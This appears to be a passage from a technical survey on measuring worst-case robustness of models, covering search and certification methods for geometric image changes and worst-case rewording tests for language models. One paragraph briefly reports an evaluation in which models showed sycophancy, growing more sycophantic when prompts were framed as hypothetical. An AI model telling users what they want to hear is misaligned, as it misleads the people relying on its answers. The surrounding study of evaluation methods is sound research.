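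An earlier gradient method, ManiFool, looks for the smallest transformation that changes the model's answer. *Geometric robustness of deep networks* (Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2017) describes how each step moves towards the boundary between two answers, then corrects the result to keep the picture within the set of transformed images. They choose the step length that most reduces the classifier's score, and carry over part of the previous step's direction, which they report makes the search less likely to get stuck. Engstrom and colleagues object that it is unclear how close the method comes to the true smallest transformation, because there are so many local peaks. If it misses a smaller one, the model looks more robust than it is.

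Methods that don't use gradients can also get stuck if they search near the worst setting found so far. In *Affine-Invariant Robust Training*, Barbany Mayor (2020) tried a simple evolution strategy, which draws a random setting near the current one and adopts it if it is worse for the model. This reduced an ordinary MNIST classifier's accuracy to 37.6% after 10 steps, and accuracy was 37.9% after 100. Ten independent random draws reduced it to 27.2%, and searching the full grid reduced it to 0%.

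A search that is too weak for testing can still be useful in training. Engstrom and colleagues trained models on the worst of ten random transformations of each image, which raised grid accuracy on ImageNet from 31.4% to 52.8%, while training on one random transformation at a time raised it only to 32.9%. Yang and colleagues got some of their best grid accuracies from models trained with gradient search. But when used as a test, gradient search greatly overstated how robust these models were. One of their CIFAR-10 models was right on 91.8% of unaltered images and 89.9% under gradient search, but only 69.7% under the grid.

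### Lower bounds and search budgets

Every search method returns the loss of a variation that the tester ran, and the neighbourhood may contain a worse one that the search missed. The worst-case loss found by search is therefore a lower bound on the true worst-case loss, and the corresponding robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. Any failure the search finds is real, provided the variation belongs in the neighbourhood, but finding none doesn't rule out failures at settings it didn't try.

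The gap between the bound and the true value can be large. For the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier above, the measured loss was 7% on the unaltered images, 39% with one random draw, 80% with ten and 97% with the grid. If one developer reported 80% from ten random draws and another reported 97% from the grid, we couldn't tell whose model was better. Scores are comparable only if the searches had equal budgets, and ideally they should also use the same method.

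Even then, the order of the models can depend on the search budget. Suppose model A fails on half the neighbourhood for 20% of images and never fails on the others, while model B fails on 1% of the neighbourhood for 60% of images. With 10 draws per image, the measured losses are 20% for A and about 6% for B. With 300 draws, they are 20% and 57%. In experiments by Engstrom and colleagues, an ordinary CIFAR-10 model was slightly more accurate than a model trained against pixel noise under the worst of ten draws (20.1% versus 19.4%), but less accurate under the grid (2.8% versus 6.0%). On MNIST, the model trained against pixel noise was more accurate than the ordinary one under gradient search (81.2% versus 79.8%), but far less accurate under the grid (1.2% versus 26.0%).

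The search budget also has to grow with the number of settings. Barbany Mayor added shear and separate horizontal and vertical scaling to the rotation and shifts, which raised the number of settings from three to six. A model trained on the worst of ten such transformations was 75.9% accurate under the worst of ten random draws, but only 39.6% accurate under the worst of a hundred.

### Upper bounds from a limit on the slope

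To show that a model is safe over a whole range, the tester needs an upper bound on the loss at settings she has not tried. She can get one if she knows how fast the loss can change. Suppose it changes by at most $L$ per degree, a property known as *Lipschitz continuity*. On an interval of angles with midpoint $m$ and half-width $h$, no angle is more than $h$ degrees from the midpoint. The loss can therefore exceed the midpoint's loss by at most $Lh$:

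$$\max_{|\theta - m| \le h} \text{loss}(\theta) \le \text{loss}(m) + Lh$$

For example, suppose the loss at the midpoint is 0.4, the limit $L$ is 0.02 per degree and the half-width is 10 degrees. The loss anywhere in the interval is then at most 0.4 + 0.02 × 10 = 0.6. If the tester has already found a loss of 0.65 elsewhere, the maximum can't be in this interval, so she can discard the interval after running the model on a single angle.

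If the best loss found so far is only 0.55, she has to keep the interval and split it. The smaller intervals have tighter bounds because their half-widths are smaller. She can keep splitting the intervals with the highest bounds until the highest remaining bound is close to the best loss found, since the true maximum lies between those two values.

This reasoning fails if the loss can jump, as the 0/1 loss does when the model's answer changes. For classifiers, testers can instead use the *margin*, which is the model's score for the correct label minus its highest score for any other label. If they can show that the margin stays above zero throughout an interval, no angle in that interval changes the answer.

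A value of $L$ is also hard to find. A large network may have no known limit on its slope that is small enough to be useful, and the slopes between tried angles give only a lower bound on $L$. In the example above, if the steepest observed slope is 0.02 but the true limit is 0.03, the correct bound is 0.4 + 0.03 × 10 = 0.7, and an interval that looked safe to discard could contain the worst angle.

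### Splitting the range without knowing the slope

DIRECT, an algorithm from 1993 whose name stands for "dividing rectangles", splits the range without needing a value for $L$. In each round, it selects the regions that would have the highest upper bound for at least one possible value of $L$. It then divides those regions into thirds and runs the model at the new midpoints.

Suppose the range runs from −27 to 27 degrees. DIRECT first tries 0, then divides the range into three 18-degree intervals with midpoints at −18, 0 and 18. Say the losses there are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. The intervals are equally wide, so the one around 18 has the highest bound whatever the slope, and DIRECT divides it next. This gives new midpoints at 12 and 24 degrees, with losses of, say, 0.45 and 0.7.

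The choice is now between a narrow interval around 24, where the loss is high, and a wide one around −18, where the loss is low but most angles are untested. With slope $K$, their bounds are $0.7 + 3K$ and $0.3 + 9K$. The wide interval has the higher bound if $K$ is above about 0.067 per degree, and the narrow one does if $K$ is below that. Since the true slope is unknown, DIRECT divides both. It therefore keeps exploring wide, untested regions while refining the most promising ones, so it can't get stuck permanently at a low peak.

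If the loss is continuous, DIRECT is guaranteed to get arbitrarily close to the maximum given enough queries, but after any fixed number of queries it may still have missed a narrow peak inside a wide interval.

*Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduces GeoRobust, which adapts the algorithm to geometric transformations. GeoRobust selects more regions in each round than DIRECT does, so that a graphics processor can evaluate them together. It also uses the slopes between the points it has tried to estimate a bound on the worst loss. Because these slopes are observed and not guaranteed, the bound can fail in the way just described.

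### A test on aircraft landing

*Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (Theau and Ducoffe, 2026) applies GeoRobust to a system that uses a camera to help aircraft land. A neural network marks the four corners of the runway in an image, and a geometric solver calculates the aircraft's position from them. The loss is the distance in metres between the calculated and true positions, and an error of more than 1,000 metres counts as a failure. On unaltered images, the median error was about 200 metres.

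The experiment used 100 images and let the camera roll by up to 2, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 30 degrees in either direction. Light turbulence causes rolls of up to about 5 degrees, and airliners rarely bank by more than 30. It compared GeoRobust with random search and with APGD, a gradient attack that adjusts its own step size. At every limit, GeoRobust left the smallest share of images within the 1,000-metre threshold. APGD did no better than random search.

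When they varied the contrast as well as the roll, APGD did worse than random search. With rolls of up to 30 degrees and contrast between 0.4 and 2.5 times normal, GeoRobust found a failure for nearly every image. They also compared the methods with equal computing time, which is fairer here than an equal number of steps because each gradient step takes longer than running the model once. With rolls of up to 10 degrees and contrast between 0.7 and 1.4 times normal, the median error that APGD found levelled off at around 500 metres, whereas GeoRobust passed 1,000 metres within 2 seconds per image.

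For images taken within about 2,600 metres of the runway, GeoRobust could make more than 90% fail with rolls of around 15 degrees. For images taken from farther away, it needed about 30 degrees.

The low peaks in the loss are probably the main reason for APGD's poor results, but the solver used in the experiment could also explain them. The usual solver has no gradient, so APGD had to use a substitute. Theau and Ducoffe show that the two solvers have similar median errors, 201 and 238 metres, and conclude that the substitute didn't cause the poor results. But the substitute also produced some extreme errors, which raised its mean relative error to 58.6%. A search for the largest error is likely to find these cases, so similar medians don't rule out a problem with the substitute. The stronger evidence for the low peaks as the cause is that gradients failed in the same way on image classifiers,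 where there was no solver.

Theau and Ducoffe count both missing positions and confidently wrong ones as failures. If the network finds no runway or fewer than four corners, the solver can't run, and they assign an error of 5,000 metres. A missing position may be less dangerous than a wrong one if the pilot or another system can detect that it is missing.

It also makes the loss jump, which invalidates the slope argument. The loss can also jump when a small change makes the network prefer a different candidate for the runway. Theau and Ducoffe's proof of convergence therefore assumes that the preferred candidate stays the same and that the solver behaves smoothly. They exclude shifts of the image because these can change the preferred candidate.

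They also report that the regions GeoRobust still considered promising shrank to less than 20% of the range within ten rounds, and describe the rest as mathematically safe. The selection rule doesn't justify that description. In the example with three intervals, DIRECT passed over the interval around 0 only because another of the same width had a higher loss at its midpoint, so the interval around 0 could still contain the maximum. The reduction shows where the search was concentrating, but it doesn't show that the model is safe over the rest of the range.

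### A test on car cameras

Searches get harder when a system has several cameras whose pictures can vary separately. In *A Black-Box Evaluation Framework for Semantic Robustness in Bird's Eye View Detection*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested models that combine pictures from all of a car's cameras into a map of the objects around it. They used driving scenes from nuScenes, whose cars have six cameras. Each picture had two scale factors and two shifts, which makes 24 settings across the six cameras. A grid with only five values for each setting would contain $5^{24}$, or about 60 quadrillion, combinations.

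They first needed a suitable loss. The usual score counts a detection as correct if it lies within a set distance of the true object, so the score jumps when a detection crosses that threshold. Their replacement adds up the distances between true objects and the nearest detections of the same type, capping each one. This loss changes gradually for detected objects, and in their tests the number of correct detections fell as the loss rose.

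Their search method, SimpleDIRECT, limits how many regions DIRECT divides in each round. It ranks regions by the loss at the centre plus half the region's width times the steepest slope observed nearby. This score is the earlier upper bound with an observed slope in place of $L$, so it guides the search but does not certify a bound on the loss.

Each search could make at most 2,000 queries on five frames, each made up of one picture from every camera. For one of the two models tested, the table shows the average number of objects it still detected correctly, compared with 38.4 in the unaltered pictures. Lower numbers mean a stronger search. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the losses found so far and uses it to choose the next setting.

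| Search | Colour | Scale and shift | Motion blur | Average run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 24.4 | 19.6 | 23.6 | 8.2 min |
| DIRECT | 24.0 | 13.8 | 22.4 | 9.5 min |
| Bayesian optimisation | 19.8 | 15.6 | 23.2 | 55.1 min |
| SimpleDIRECT, 3 regions per round | 23.2 | 14.4 | 21.4 | 9.6 min |

No method was best on every variation. The methods that split the range beat random search clearly on scale and shift, but by at most a couple of objects on colour and motion blur. Bayesian optimisation was best on colour but took almost six times as long as SimpleDIRECT. Differences of one or two objects on five frames may be due to chance.

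In a larger comparison, on 6,019 frames, random search looked much weaker. For a model that scored 0.263 on unaltered frames, where higher is better, random colour changes reduced the score to 0.252 and optimised ones to 0.101. But random search had only five attempts per frame. With 2,000 queries in the smaller test, it came close to SimpleDIRECT on colour, so the small number of attempts probably explains part of the gap. However, Wang and colleagues optimised the changes on only 300 frames and reused them on the frames that followed, so a separate search for each frame might have lowered the score further.

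They also used SimpleDIRECT, with up to 2,500 queries, to compare ten models on a small validation set. Two of them, a version of PETR and a version of PolarFormer, scored almost the same on unaltered frames, 0.402 and 0.408, but under the worst motion blur the search found, PETR fell to 0.189 and PolarFormer to 0.326.

BEVDet had the most dramatic drop, from 0.356 to exactly zero under each of the three kinds of change, although it had withstood randomly generated corruptions well in earlier work. Wang and colleagues suggest that the way BEVDet alters its training images may have made it fragile. Scoring exactly zero on changes as different as colour and blur could also mean that the test fed it the images incorrectly, so the result needs a separate check.

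### Certified methods and their cost

A *certified* method proves that no setting in a range changes the model's answer. It has to deal with the unknown slope, which it can do by applying the slope limit to the pixels instead of the network. As a picture rotates, each pixel's brightness follows a curve that depends only on the original image and the rotation formula, so the tester can calculate how steep the curve can be without knowing anything about the model.

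For each interval of angles, the method encloses every pixel's curve between two straight lines. To draw the upper line, it fits a line to the curve at sampled angles, then raises it enough to cover the angles in between. Suppose the curve rises above the fitted line by at most 0.004 at the samples, the samples are 0.2 degrees apart, and the gap between curve and line can change by at most 0.03 per degree. No angle is more than 0.1 degrees from a sample, so the gap is at most 0.004 + 0.03 × 0.1 = 0.007 anywhere. Raising the line by 0.007 therefore puts the whole curve on or below it.

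The lines then go to a *verifier*, a program that calculates limits on what a network can output for a whole set of inputs. If the lowest possible margin is above zero, the model is safe at every angle in the interval. If not, the model may still be safe, because the lines also allow combinations of pixel values that no rotation produces. The method can then split the interval and try again, or leave the case undecided. Unlike a search, a certified method can't miss a failure in a range it has certified, but it can fail to certify a robust model.

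Recent work tries to tighten the enclosure so that fewer cases remain undecided. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) uses lines with several straight pieces, which can follow a curve more closely than a single line. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) present Super-DeepG in *Certified geometric robustness*. It handles rotation, scaling, shearing and translation, and runs on graphics processors. They report that it is more precise and efficient than earlier methods.

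Theau and Ducoffe propose using GeoRobust to find the most dangerous parts of a range, then running a verifier on only those parts. This would save time in confirming where a model is weak, but certifying the whole range would still require running the verifier on the remaining parts.

Covering the whole range takes much more computation as settings are added. If the tester wants the bound on each interval to exceed the loss at its midpoint by at most 0.05, the earlier limit of 0.02 per degree allows a half-width of at most 2.5 degrees. A range of 60 degrees then takes 12 intervals. With $d$ settings that each take 12 intervals, she has $12^d$ boxes to check, which is 1,728 for three settings and about 3 million for six. The true number is higher, because a box has to allow for changes in all its settings at once and must be narrower in each direction to keep the total under 0.05. Discarding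 boxes early helps, but in the worst case the number to check still grows exponentially with the number of settings. The number of points in a grid also grows exponentially, but a tester can use a coarser grid and accept a weaker lower bound, whereas a certificate has to cover every box.

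## Searching for the worst rewording of a text

The neighbourhood of a text is a very large set of separate sentences. A rotation of 5 degrees lies halfway between rotations of 4 and 6 degrees, but no sentence lies halfway between "Who wrote this novel?" and "Who is this novel's author?" In the earlier example, word swaps alone gave a ten-word question about 60 million versions, and people have many other ways to rephrase. Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, writes that we can express the same thoughts in "virtually infinite ways".

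Most of the search methods for images don't work on text. Gradient ascent needs a setting that can change by a small amount. A language model has a gradient with respect to the numbers that represent each word, but a small step along it usually leads to numbers that don't represent any word. The search then has to jump to a real word nearby, where the loss may be quite different. Testers who can only use a model through a company's interface usually can't compute the gradient. DIRECT needs no gradient, but it needs intervals with midpoints, which a set of sentences doesn't have. The tester therefore has to write candidate rewordings, run the model on them and keep the worst.

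### Fixed lists and step-by-step search

The simpler approach is to write $k$ rewordings of every question in advance, run the model on the original and the rewordings, and keep the highest loss for each question. This takes $k+1$ queries per question. A person can check each rewording once, and the same list can then be used to test every model. But a short list will usually miss a failure that only a few wordings in a thousand trigger, just as a few random rotations miss a narrow range of failing angles.

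An *adaptive* search uses the model's answers to decide what to try next. It rewords the question in several ways, runs the model on each version, keeps the few with the highest loss, rewords those, and repeats. Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, describe the same kind of loop for finding the best prompt, which keeps the best versions in each round instead of the worst.

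The search needs a graded loss, such as 1 minus the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer. With 0/1 loss, all candidates tie until the model gets one wrong, which ends the search.

Searching near a bad wording helps only if its rewordings tend to be bad too. Suppose 1% of all rewordings make the model fail, but 20% of those close to one near-failure do. If a tester finds the near-failure in her first ten queries and uses ten more to try rewordings of it, she has an 89% chance of finding a failure in the second ten. If bad wordings don't cluster, the second ten are no better than random draws, and she has an 18% chance of finding a failure across all twenty.

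Repeated rewording also lets the meaning drift. If each step preserves the meaning 95% of the time, five steps preserve it only 77% of the time. The search makes this worse because it keeps rewordings where the model's answer is marked wrong, and a correct answer to a question whose meaning has changed is often marked wrong.

### HELM's worst-case score

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) presented HELM, a well-known benchmark from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, and tested 30 language models from 12 organisations. To measure robustness, HELM applied several fixed transformations to each test question or text and counted the model's worst result across the versions.

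HELM uses natural and fairly mild changes, such as different capitalisation and common misspellings, so most of its variations aren't rewordings in the ordinary sense. It applies them to classification, question answering and information retrieval, but not to long generated texts, where it is hard to define how the correct output should change. For two datasets it also includes edits that change the correct answer. These are a useful check, because a model that ignored the wording completely would look perfectly stable on edits that keep the answer the same.

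Liang and colleagues left out adaptive search because it needs many queries per question, each depending on the results of earlier ones, and they judged this infeasible at their scale. Their evaluation already took about 17.4 million queries, and the commercial models alone cost $38,001. Running 100 times as many queries would have raised the cost of the commercial models to about $3.8 million.

Accurate models were generally robust too, with serious exceptions. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, the Microsoft and NVIDIA model TNLG v2 had the third-highest accuracy, at 72.6%, but scored 38.9% across the transformed versions.

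Stanford CRFM's *HELM Lite* (2023), a later version of HELM, dropped the metric's transformations because the simple robustness scores correlated well with accuracy. That is a good reason if the aim is to rank models with less computation. But a correlation across models isn't enough to predict how far a given model's score will drop, as TNLG v2 shows, and a correlation found mainly with typos may not hold for real rewordings. systems-analysis.ru's *HELM Benchmark* reports that HELM entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026 and that CRFM no longer plans to add evaluations to the official leaderboards, so the metric is unlikely to return to them.

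### Ten paraphrases for each query

Cao and colleagues built RobustAlpacaEval, a benchmark of actual rewordings. They took a small set of varied user requests, had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each, and reviewed and revised every paraphrase by hand. GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's answer with a reference answer that GPT-4 Turbo had written, and estimated the probability that the model's answer was better. A score of 50% means that the model's answers were judged as good as the reference answers.

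For each request, they recorded the lowest, average and highest score across the eleven wordings, then averaged each of these over all requests. If the loss is 1 minus the score, the "worst" column below is 1 minus the average worst-case loss.

| Model | Worst | Average | Best | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 5.4% | 19.5% | 43.5% | 13.3 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 4.8% | 24.0% | 52.1% | 16.3 |
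| Llama-2-70b-chat | 9.4% | 29.2% | 54.9% | 15.6 |
| Gemma-1.1-2b-it | 4.4% | 15.3% | 36.6% | 11.8 |
| Gemma-1.1-7b-it | 8.7% | 31.0% | 62.4% | 19.1 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct | 4.2% | 21.8% | 45.3% | 14.6 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 5.4% | 20.0% | 39.9% | 12.9 |

The 70-billion-parameter Llama model slightly beat the reference with the best wording and almost always lost to it with the worst. Cao and colleagues conclude that larger models perform better on average but are no more robust, because their scores vary at least as much across wordings.

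This conclusion depends on measuring robustness by the standard deviation. A small model that scores close to zero on most wordings has little room to vary. As a share of the average score, the standard deviation fell from 68% for the smallest Llama model to 53% for the largest, and from 77% to 61% for the Gemma models. The worst score rose by about 4 points in both families but was still low, and the middle Llama model did slightly worse than the smallest. All seven models are now old, and their scores may be a poor guide to how current models perform.

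Cao and colleagues also asked whether models share their worst wordings. If they did, a tester could find the bad wordings once and reuse them. For each model, they ranked the wordings of each request by score. They then used *Kendall's W*, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), to measure how well the rankings agreed across models. It was 0.55 for the two Gemma models and 0.44 for the three Llama models, which they describe as moderate agreement, and 0.24 for all seven models.

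In fact it is weaker than that, because $W$ depends on how many models there are. The rankings of $m$ models that have nothing in common produce an average $W$ of $1/m$, which is 0.5 for two models and 0.33 for three. We can correct for this by converting $W$ to the average rank correlation between pairs of models:

$$\bar{\rho} = \frac{mW-1}{m-1}$$

This gives about 0.10 for Gemma, 0.16 for Llama and 0.11 for all seven, where 0 means no agreement. Knowing which wording is worst for one model therefore barely helps to predict which is worst for another. Cao and colleagues also found that neither the model's hidden states nor its *perplexity*, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model, reliably predicted which wording would do badly, so a tester has to run the model on each wording to find out.

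### Measurements on newer models

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models, from the small BLOOM-560m to Mistral Large, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini wrote five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks. On average, a model gave more than one answer across the original and its five paraphrases for 15% to 30% of the questions, depending on the benchmark.

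Only one of the four options is correct, so a model that gives different answers to two wordings of the same question must get at least one wrong. The worst-of-six loss was therefore at least 15% to 30% on average, before counting the questions that a model got wrong in every wording.

Average accuracy changed much less. Lunardi and colleagues simulated 1,000 tests, each with one randomly chosen wording per question. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, 28 of the 34 models scored higher on the original questions than on the simulated tests, but their ranking stayed nearly the same. The drop may have occurred because the models had seen the original questions in training. It was somewhat more common on older benchmarks, which are more likely to have leaked into training data, but the correlation wasn't statistically significant.

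Navarro Carranza (2025) raises the same possibility in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*. He tested Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 300 questions from each of two sets of school science questions, and accuracy fell by 6 to 10 percentage points when the questions were paraphrased. He used only one paraphrase per question, so the test estimates the average effect of rewording and doesn't search for the worst case.

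*FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) tested which kinds of change matter for three older models (BERT, GPT-2 and T5) and five large ones (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1). GPT-4o edited the test examples in up to 17 ways, including typos, synonyms, casual style and a change from active to passive voice. After people checked the edits, about 100 examples remained for each kind of change in each task. The score is the percentage of examples on which a model went from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

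The effects depended heavily on the task. When models had to work out whom a pronoun referred to, rewriting the text in the passive voice flipped 26% of results on average, while adding spelling errors flipped 5.5%. For GPT-5, the passive voice flipped only 9.5%. Across the tasks, fluent changes generally caused more flips than corrupted text, so a test that relies on typos, as HELM's largely did, can miss much of a model's weakness.

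Some FLUKE edits aren't paraphrases. Negation, for example, often changes the correct answer, and it caused more flips than any other edit in the tests of school mathematics and instruction following. With negation excluded, GPT-5 flipped on 1.2% of the mathematics problems and 7.6% of the instructions.

Larger models flipped less often, up to a point. On the mathematics problems, again without negation, Llama 3.1 flipped on 9.8% of examples with 8 billion parameters, 3.1% with 70 billion and 4.4% with 405 billion. The drop from 8 to 70 billion is large, but the difference between the two larger models may be due to chance, since there were only about 100 examples per kind of change.

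Other recent work replaces the worst case with a guarantee about random changes. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, tested base versions of Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-3-7B with 200 random changes per example, such as typos and altered formatting. One of their bounds says that, with probability at least $1-\phi$, random changes to $m$ prompts move a given model output by no more than

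$$C + \sqrt{\frac{Vm}{\phi}}$$

where $C$ limits the average shift and $V$ limits the variance. For one prompt with $C = 0.2$, $V = 0.01$ and $\phi = 5\%$, the bound is about 0.65. If the output lies farther than that from the point where the answer changes, at least 95% of random changes leave the answer alone. The other 5% may include the worst one, so this is no substitute for a bound on the worst-case loss.

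### Failures caused by rigid scoring

A model can also lose points because a correct answer is scored as wrong. Some multiple-choice tests compare the probabilities the model assigns to the option labels, without using a full reply. Tests with open answers may require an exact format. If a new wording leads the model to write "the second option" when the scoring program accepts only "B", the model gets no credit for a correct answer.

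Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that this explains much of the reported sensitivity to wording. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2-7B, Gemma-2-9B, Ministral-8B, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash on six benchmarks. They put each question into 12 templates that varied the instructions and the answer format but not the question. They scored the answers both with the usual rigid rules and with a language model that was shown the correct answer and judged whether the reply matched it.

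On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under rigid scoring ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, its accuracy averaged 90% and the standard deviation was half a point.

The middle columns below show how closely the models' ranking under one template matched their ranking under another, where 1 is a perfect match. For the last column, human annotators marked one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark. The column gives the share of those questions that the model got right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12.

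| Benchmark | Rank correlation, rigid scoring | Rank correlation, judge | Same result under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | no rigid rule | 0.81 | 88% |

For the first three benchmarks, both correlations cover the same four open models. Hua and colleagues report higher correlations with the judge across all seven models, such as 0.90 on GPQA, but part of the increase comes from adding three models. On MATH, where the rigid rules recognise equivalent formulas, the judge made almost no difference, which supports their explanation.

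The objection probably applies to Lunardi and colleagues, who took the model's single most probable next token (a word or part of a word) as its answer. They report 66% accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B on ARC-Challenge, while Hua and colleagues report 83% with a judge. The two studies also used different prompts and selections of questions, but a 17-point gap suggests the stricter scoring missed some correct answers. Navarro Carranza also acknowledges some of the errors he counted seem to come from the required format. RobustAlpacaEval used a judge from the start, so rigid matching can't explain its wide range of scores.

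The last column shows what remains. Across all six benchmarks, 73% of the questions had the same result under every template. Hua and colleagues take this as evidence that templates hardly matter, which is true of average accuracy, because the questions a model loses under one template roughly balance those it gains. But the worst-case loss counts a question as failed if the model gets it wrong under any template. On the other 27% of questions, the model was right under at least one of the 12 templates and wrong under at least one other, so the best-case and worst-case scores differ by 27 points. On GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, they differ by 48 points.

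### When random outputs look like bad wordings

A language model's output is often partly random, so the same question can get a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. This randomness has little effect on an average over many questions, but it can severely distort the maximum loss over rewordings of a question.

Suppose a model answers every wording of a question correctly with probability 0.9, independently each time, so wording has no effect. If a tester runs each of eleven wordings once, the chance that all eleven answers are correct is $0.9^{11}$, or 31%. She would report a worst-of-11 accuracy of 31% for a model that is 90% accurate on every wording. With five wordings the score would be 59%, and with 100 it would be almost zero.

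For images, the model's answer to a given variation was assumed to be fixed, so the measured worst-case loss was a lower bound on the true one. When outputs are random, the measured loss can exceed the true one. If the loss of a wording means its average loss over repeated runs, every wording in this example has a loss of 10%, so the true worst-case loss is also 10%, but the test gives 69%. That figure is how often at least one of eleven attempts will fail, which doesn't show that any wording is bad.

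Flip rates like those in FLUKE have the same problem. If a model is right 90% of the time, two runs of the same question disagree in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of cases. We therefore need to compare a measured flip rate with the flip rate for an unchanged question. On mathematics, GPT-5's results flipped so rarely that there can't have been much noise. On instruction following, nearly every kind of change except negation, from punctuation to casual or old-fashioned wording, flipped between 5% and 9% of its results. If wording were the main cause, we might expect the rates to differ more between kinds of change, so many of these flips could be noise.

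The remedy is to run each wording several times and split its runs into two halves. The tester picks the wording with the most failures in the first half, then measures how often it fails in the second half alone. Luck in the first half may affect which wording she picks, but it doesn't affect the results in the second half.

In the example with no wording effect, suppose she makes ten runs per wording in the first half. Some wordings will fail more than others by chance, and the worst-looking one will be right only about 73% of the time on average. In the second half, the same wording will average 90%, its true accuracy.

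Suppose accuracy is 90% on ten of the wordings and 50% on one. With ten runs each, she will pick the bad wording about nine times in ten. Her second-half score will then average about 54%, slightly above the true worst case of 50%, because she sometimes picks the wrong wording. On average, the measured loss can't exceed the true worst-case loss, so it is again a lower bound.

If she makes ten runs of every wording in both halves, each question takes 220 runs. But only the chosen wording needs runs in the second half, so 120 are enough. She can use fewer if she has many questions, because random errors in the second-half scores tend to cancel when she averages over questions. Fewer runs in the first half make it harder to identify the worst wording, so she will find less of the true loss, but they don't inflate the result.

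Repeated runs are also useful for *alignment evaluations*, which test traits such as honesty rather than ability. In mid-2026, a small exploratory project tested 14 models of widely varying ability for honesty, willingness to persuade people of harmful or false claims, and sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear). It ran each original prompt 20 times and each of 26 variations four times. On the sycophancy test, the behavior of nearly all the models varied more when the prompt changed than when the same prompt was repeated. The results of the other two tests were less clear.

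The changes were mostly inconsistent in direction, but presenting a situation as hypothetical made models more sycophantic. That framing arguably changes the question as well as its wording. Each test used only two or three original prompts, so the results may not hold for other prompts.

Setting a model to choose its most probable word every time, as Hua and colleagues did, removes most of the randomness, so a wording that fails will generally fail again when the run is repeated. But when two answers are almost equally probable, any small change to the text, even an extra blank line, may switch the model's answer. The failure is real for that exact text, but the tester can't conclude that the phrasing caused it unless harmless changes like adding a blank line cause fewer failures than rewording does.

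## What a worst-case score says about average loss after a shift

A search over images or rewordings gives a worst-case loss for inputs drawn from the test distribution $P$, but an operator usually wants to know the expected loss under the distribution in use, $Q$. The worst-case loss is an upper bound on that average when the shift only moves each input within its own neighbourhood.

### When the maximum is a guarantee

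Suppose the cameras in use tilt some road images and darken others, but never beyond the tested ranges, and nothing else changes. We can then draw a case from $Q$ in two steps. We draw an image $x$ with label $y$ from $P$, then replace $x$ with some variation $x'$ from $N(x)$ and keep the label. The rule for choosing $x'$ can be anything, such as a random tilt, the same tilt for every image, or a different one for each. Whatever the rule, $x'$ is a member of $N(x)$, so its loss can't exceed the largest loss in $N(x)$. This holds for every case, so it also holds on average:

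$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\text{loss}(f(x'), y)] \le \mathbb{E}_P\left[\max_{x'' \in N(x)} \text{loss}(f(x''), y)\right]$$

If the true worst-case loss is 10%, the model will misread at most 10% of the images in use, however common each tilt or brightness is. The limit can't be lower without more information, because a shift that turned every image into its worst variation would make the model misread 10% of them.

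The guarantee requires the true worst-case loss, but a search gives only a lower bound on it. In the earlier example, ten random draws per image gave an error rate of 2.9%. A tester who treated that figure as an upper limit could see more than three times as many errors in use. She has a guarantee only if she has tried every variation or has a certificate for the whole range.

The same result appears in the theory of optimal transport, which measures the distance between two distributions by how far cases must be moved to turn one into the other. The *∞-Wasserstein distance* between $P$ and $Q$ is roughly the smallest $r$ such that $P$ can be turned into $Q$ without moving any case farther than $r$. If $N(x)$ consists of everything within distance $r$ of $x$, the worst-case loss under $P$ equals the highest expected loss over all distributions within ∞-Wasserstein distance $r$ of $P$. *Learning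 Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization* (2020) proves this for the 0/1 loss, and *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) proves it for any loss that is continuous or takes finitely many values. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) points out that training a model against an attacker is therefore the same as training it against the worst distribution within that distance of $P$.

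Other transport distances limit the average distance instead of the largest one, and the guarantee doesn't hold for them. With an average limit of 1 degree, a shift could leave nine images unchanged and rotate the tenth by 10 degrees, which a worst-case score for rotations of up to 1 degree doesn't cover. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* shows that the highest expected loss under an average limit is at least as high as under a limit of the same size on every case.

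Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021) prove a related result in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*. They consider a linear model and shifts that move every input by the same amount without changing the correct answer. The expected loss after the worst such shift is at most the worst-case loss, for the same reason as with the single rotation applied to every image in the earlier example.

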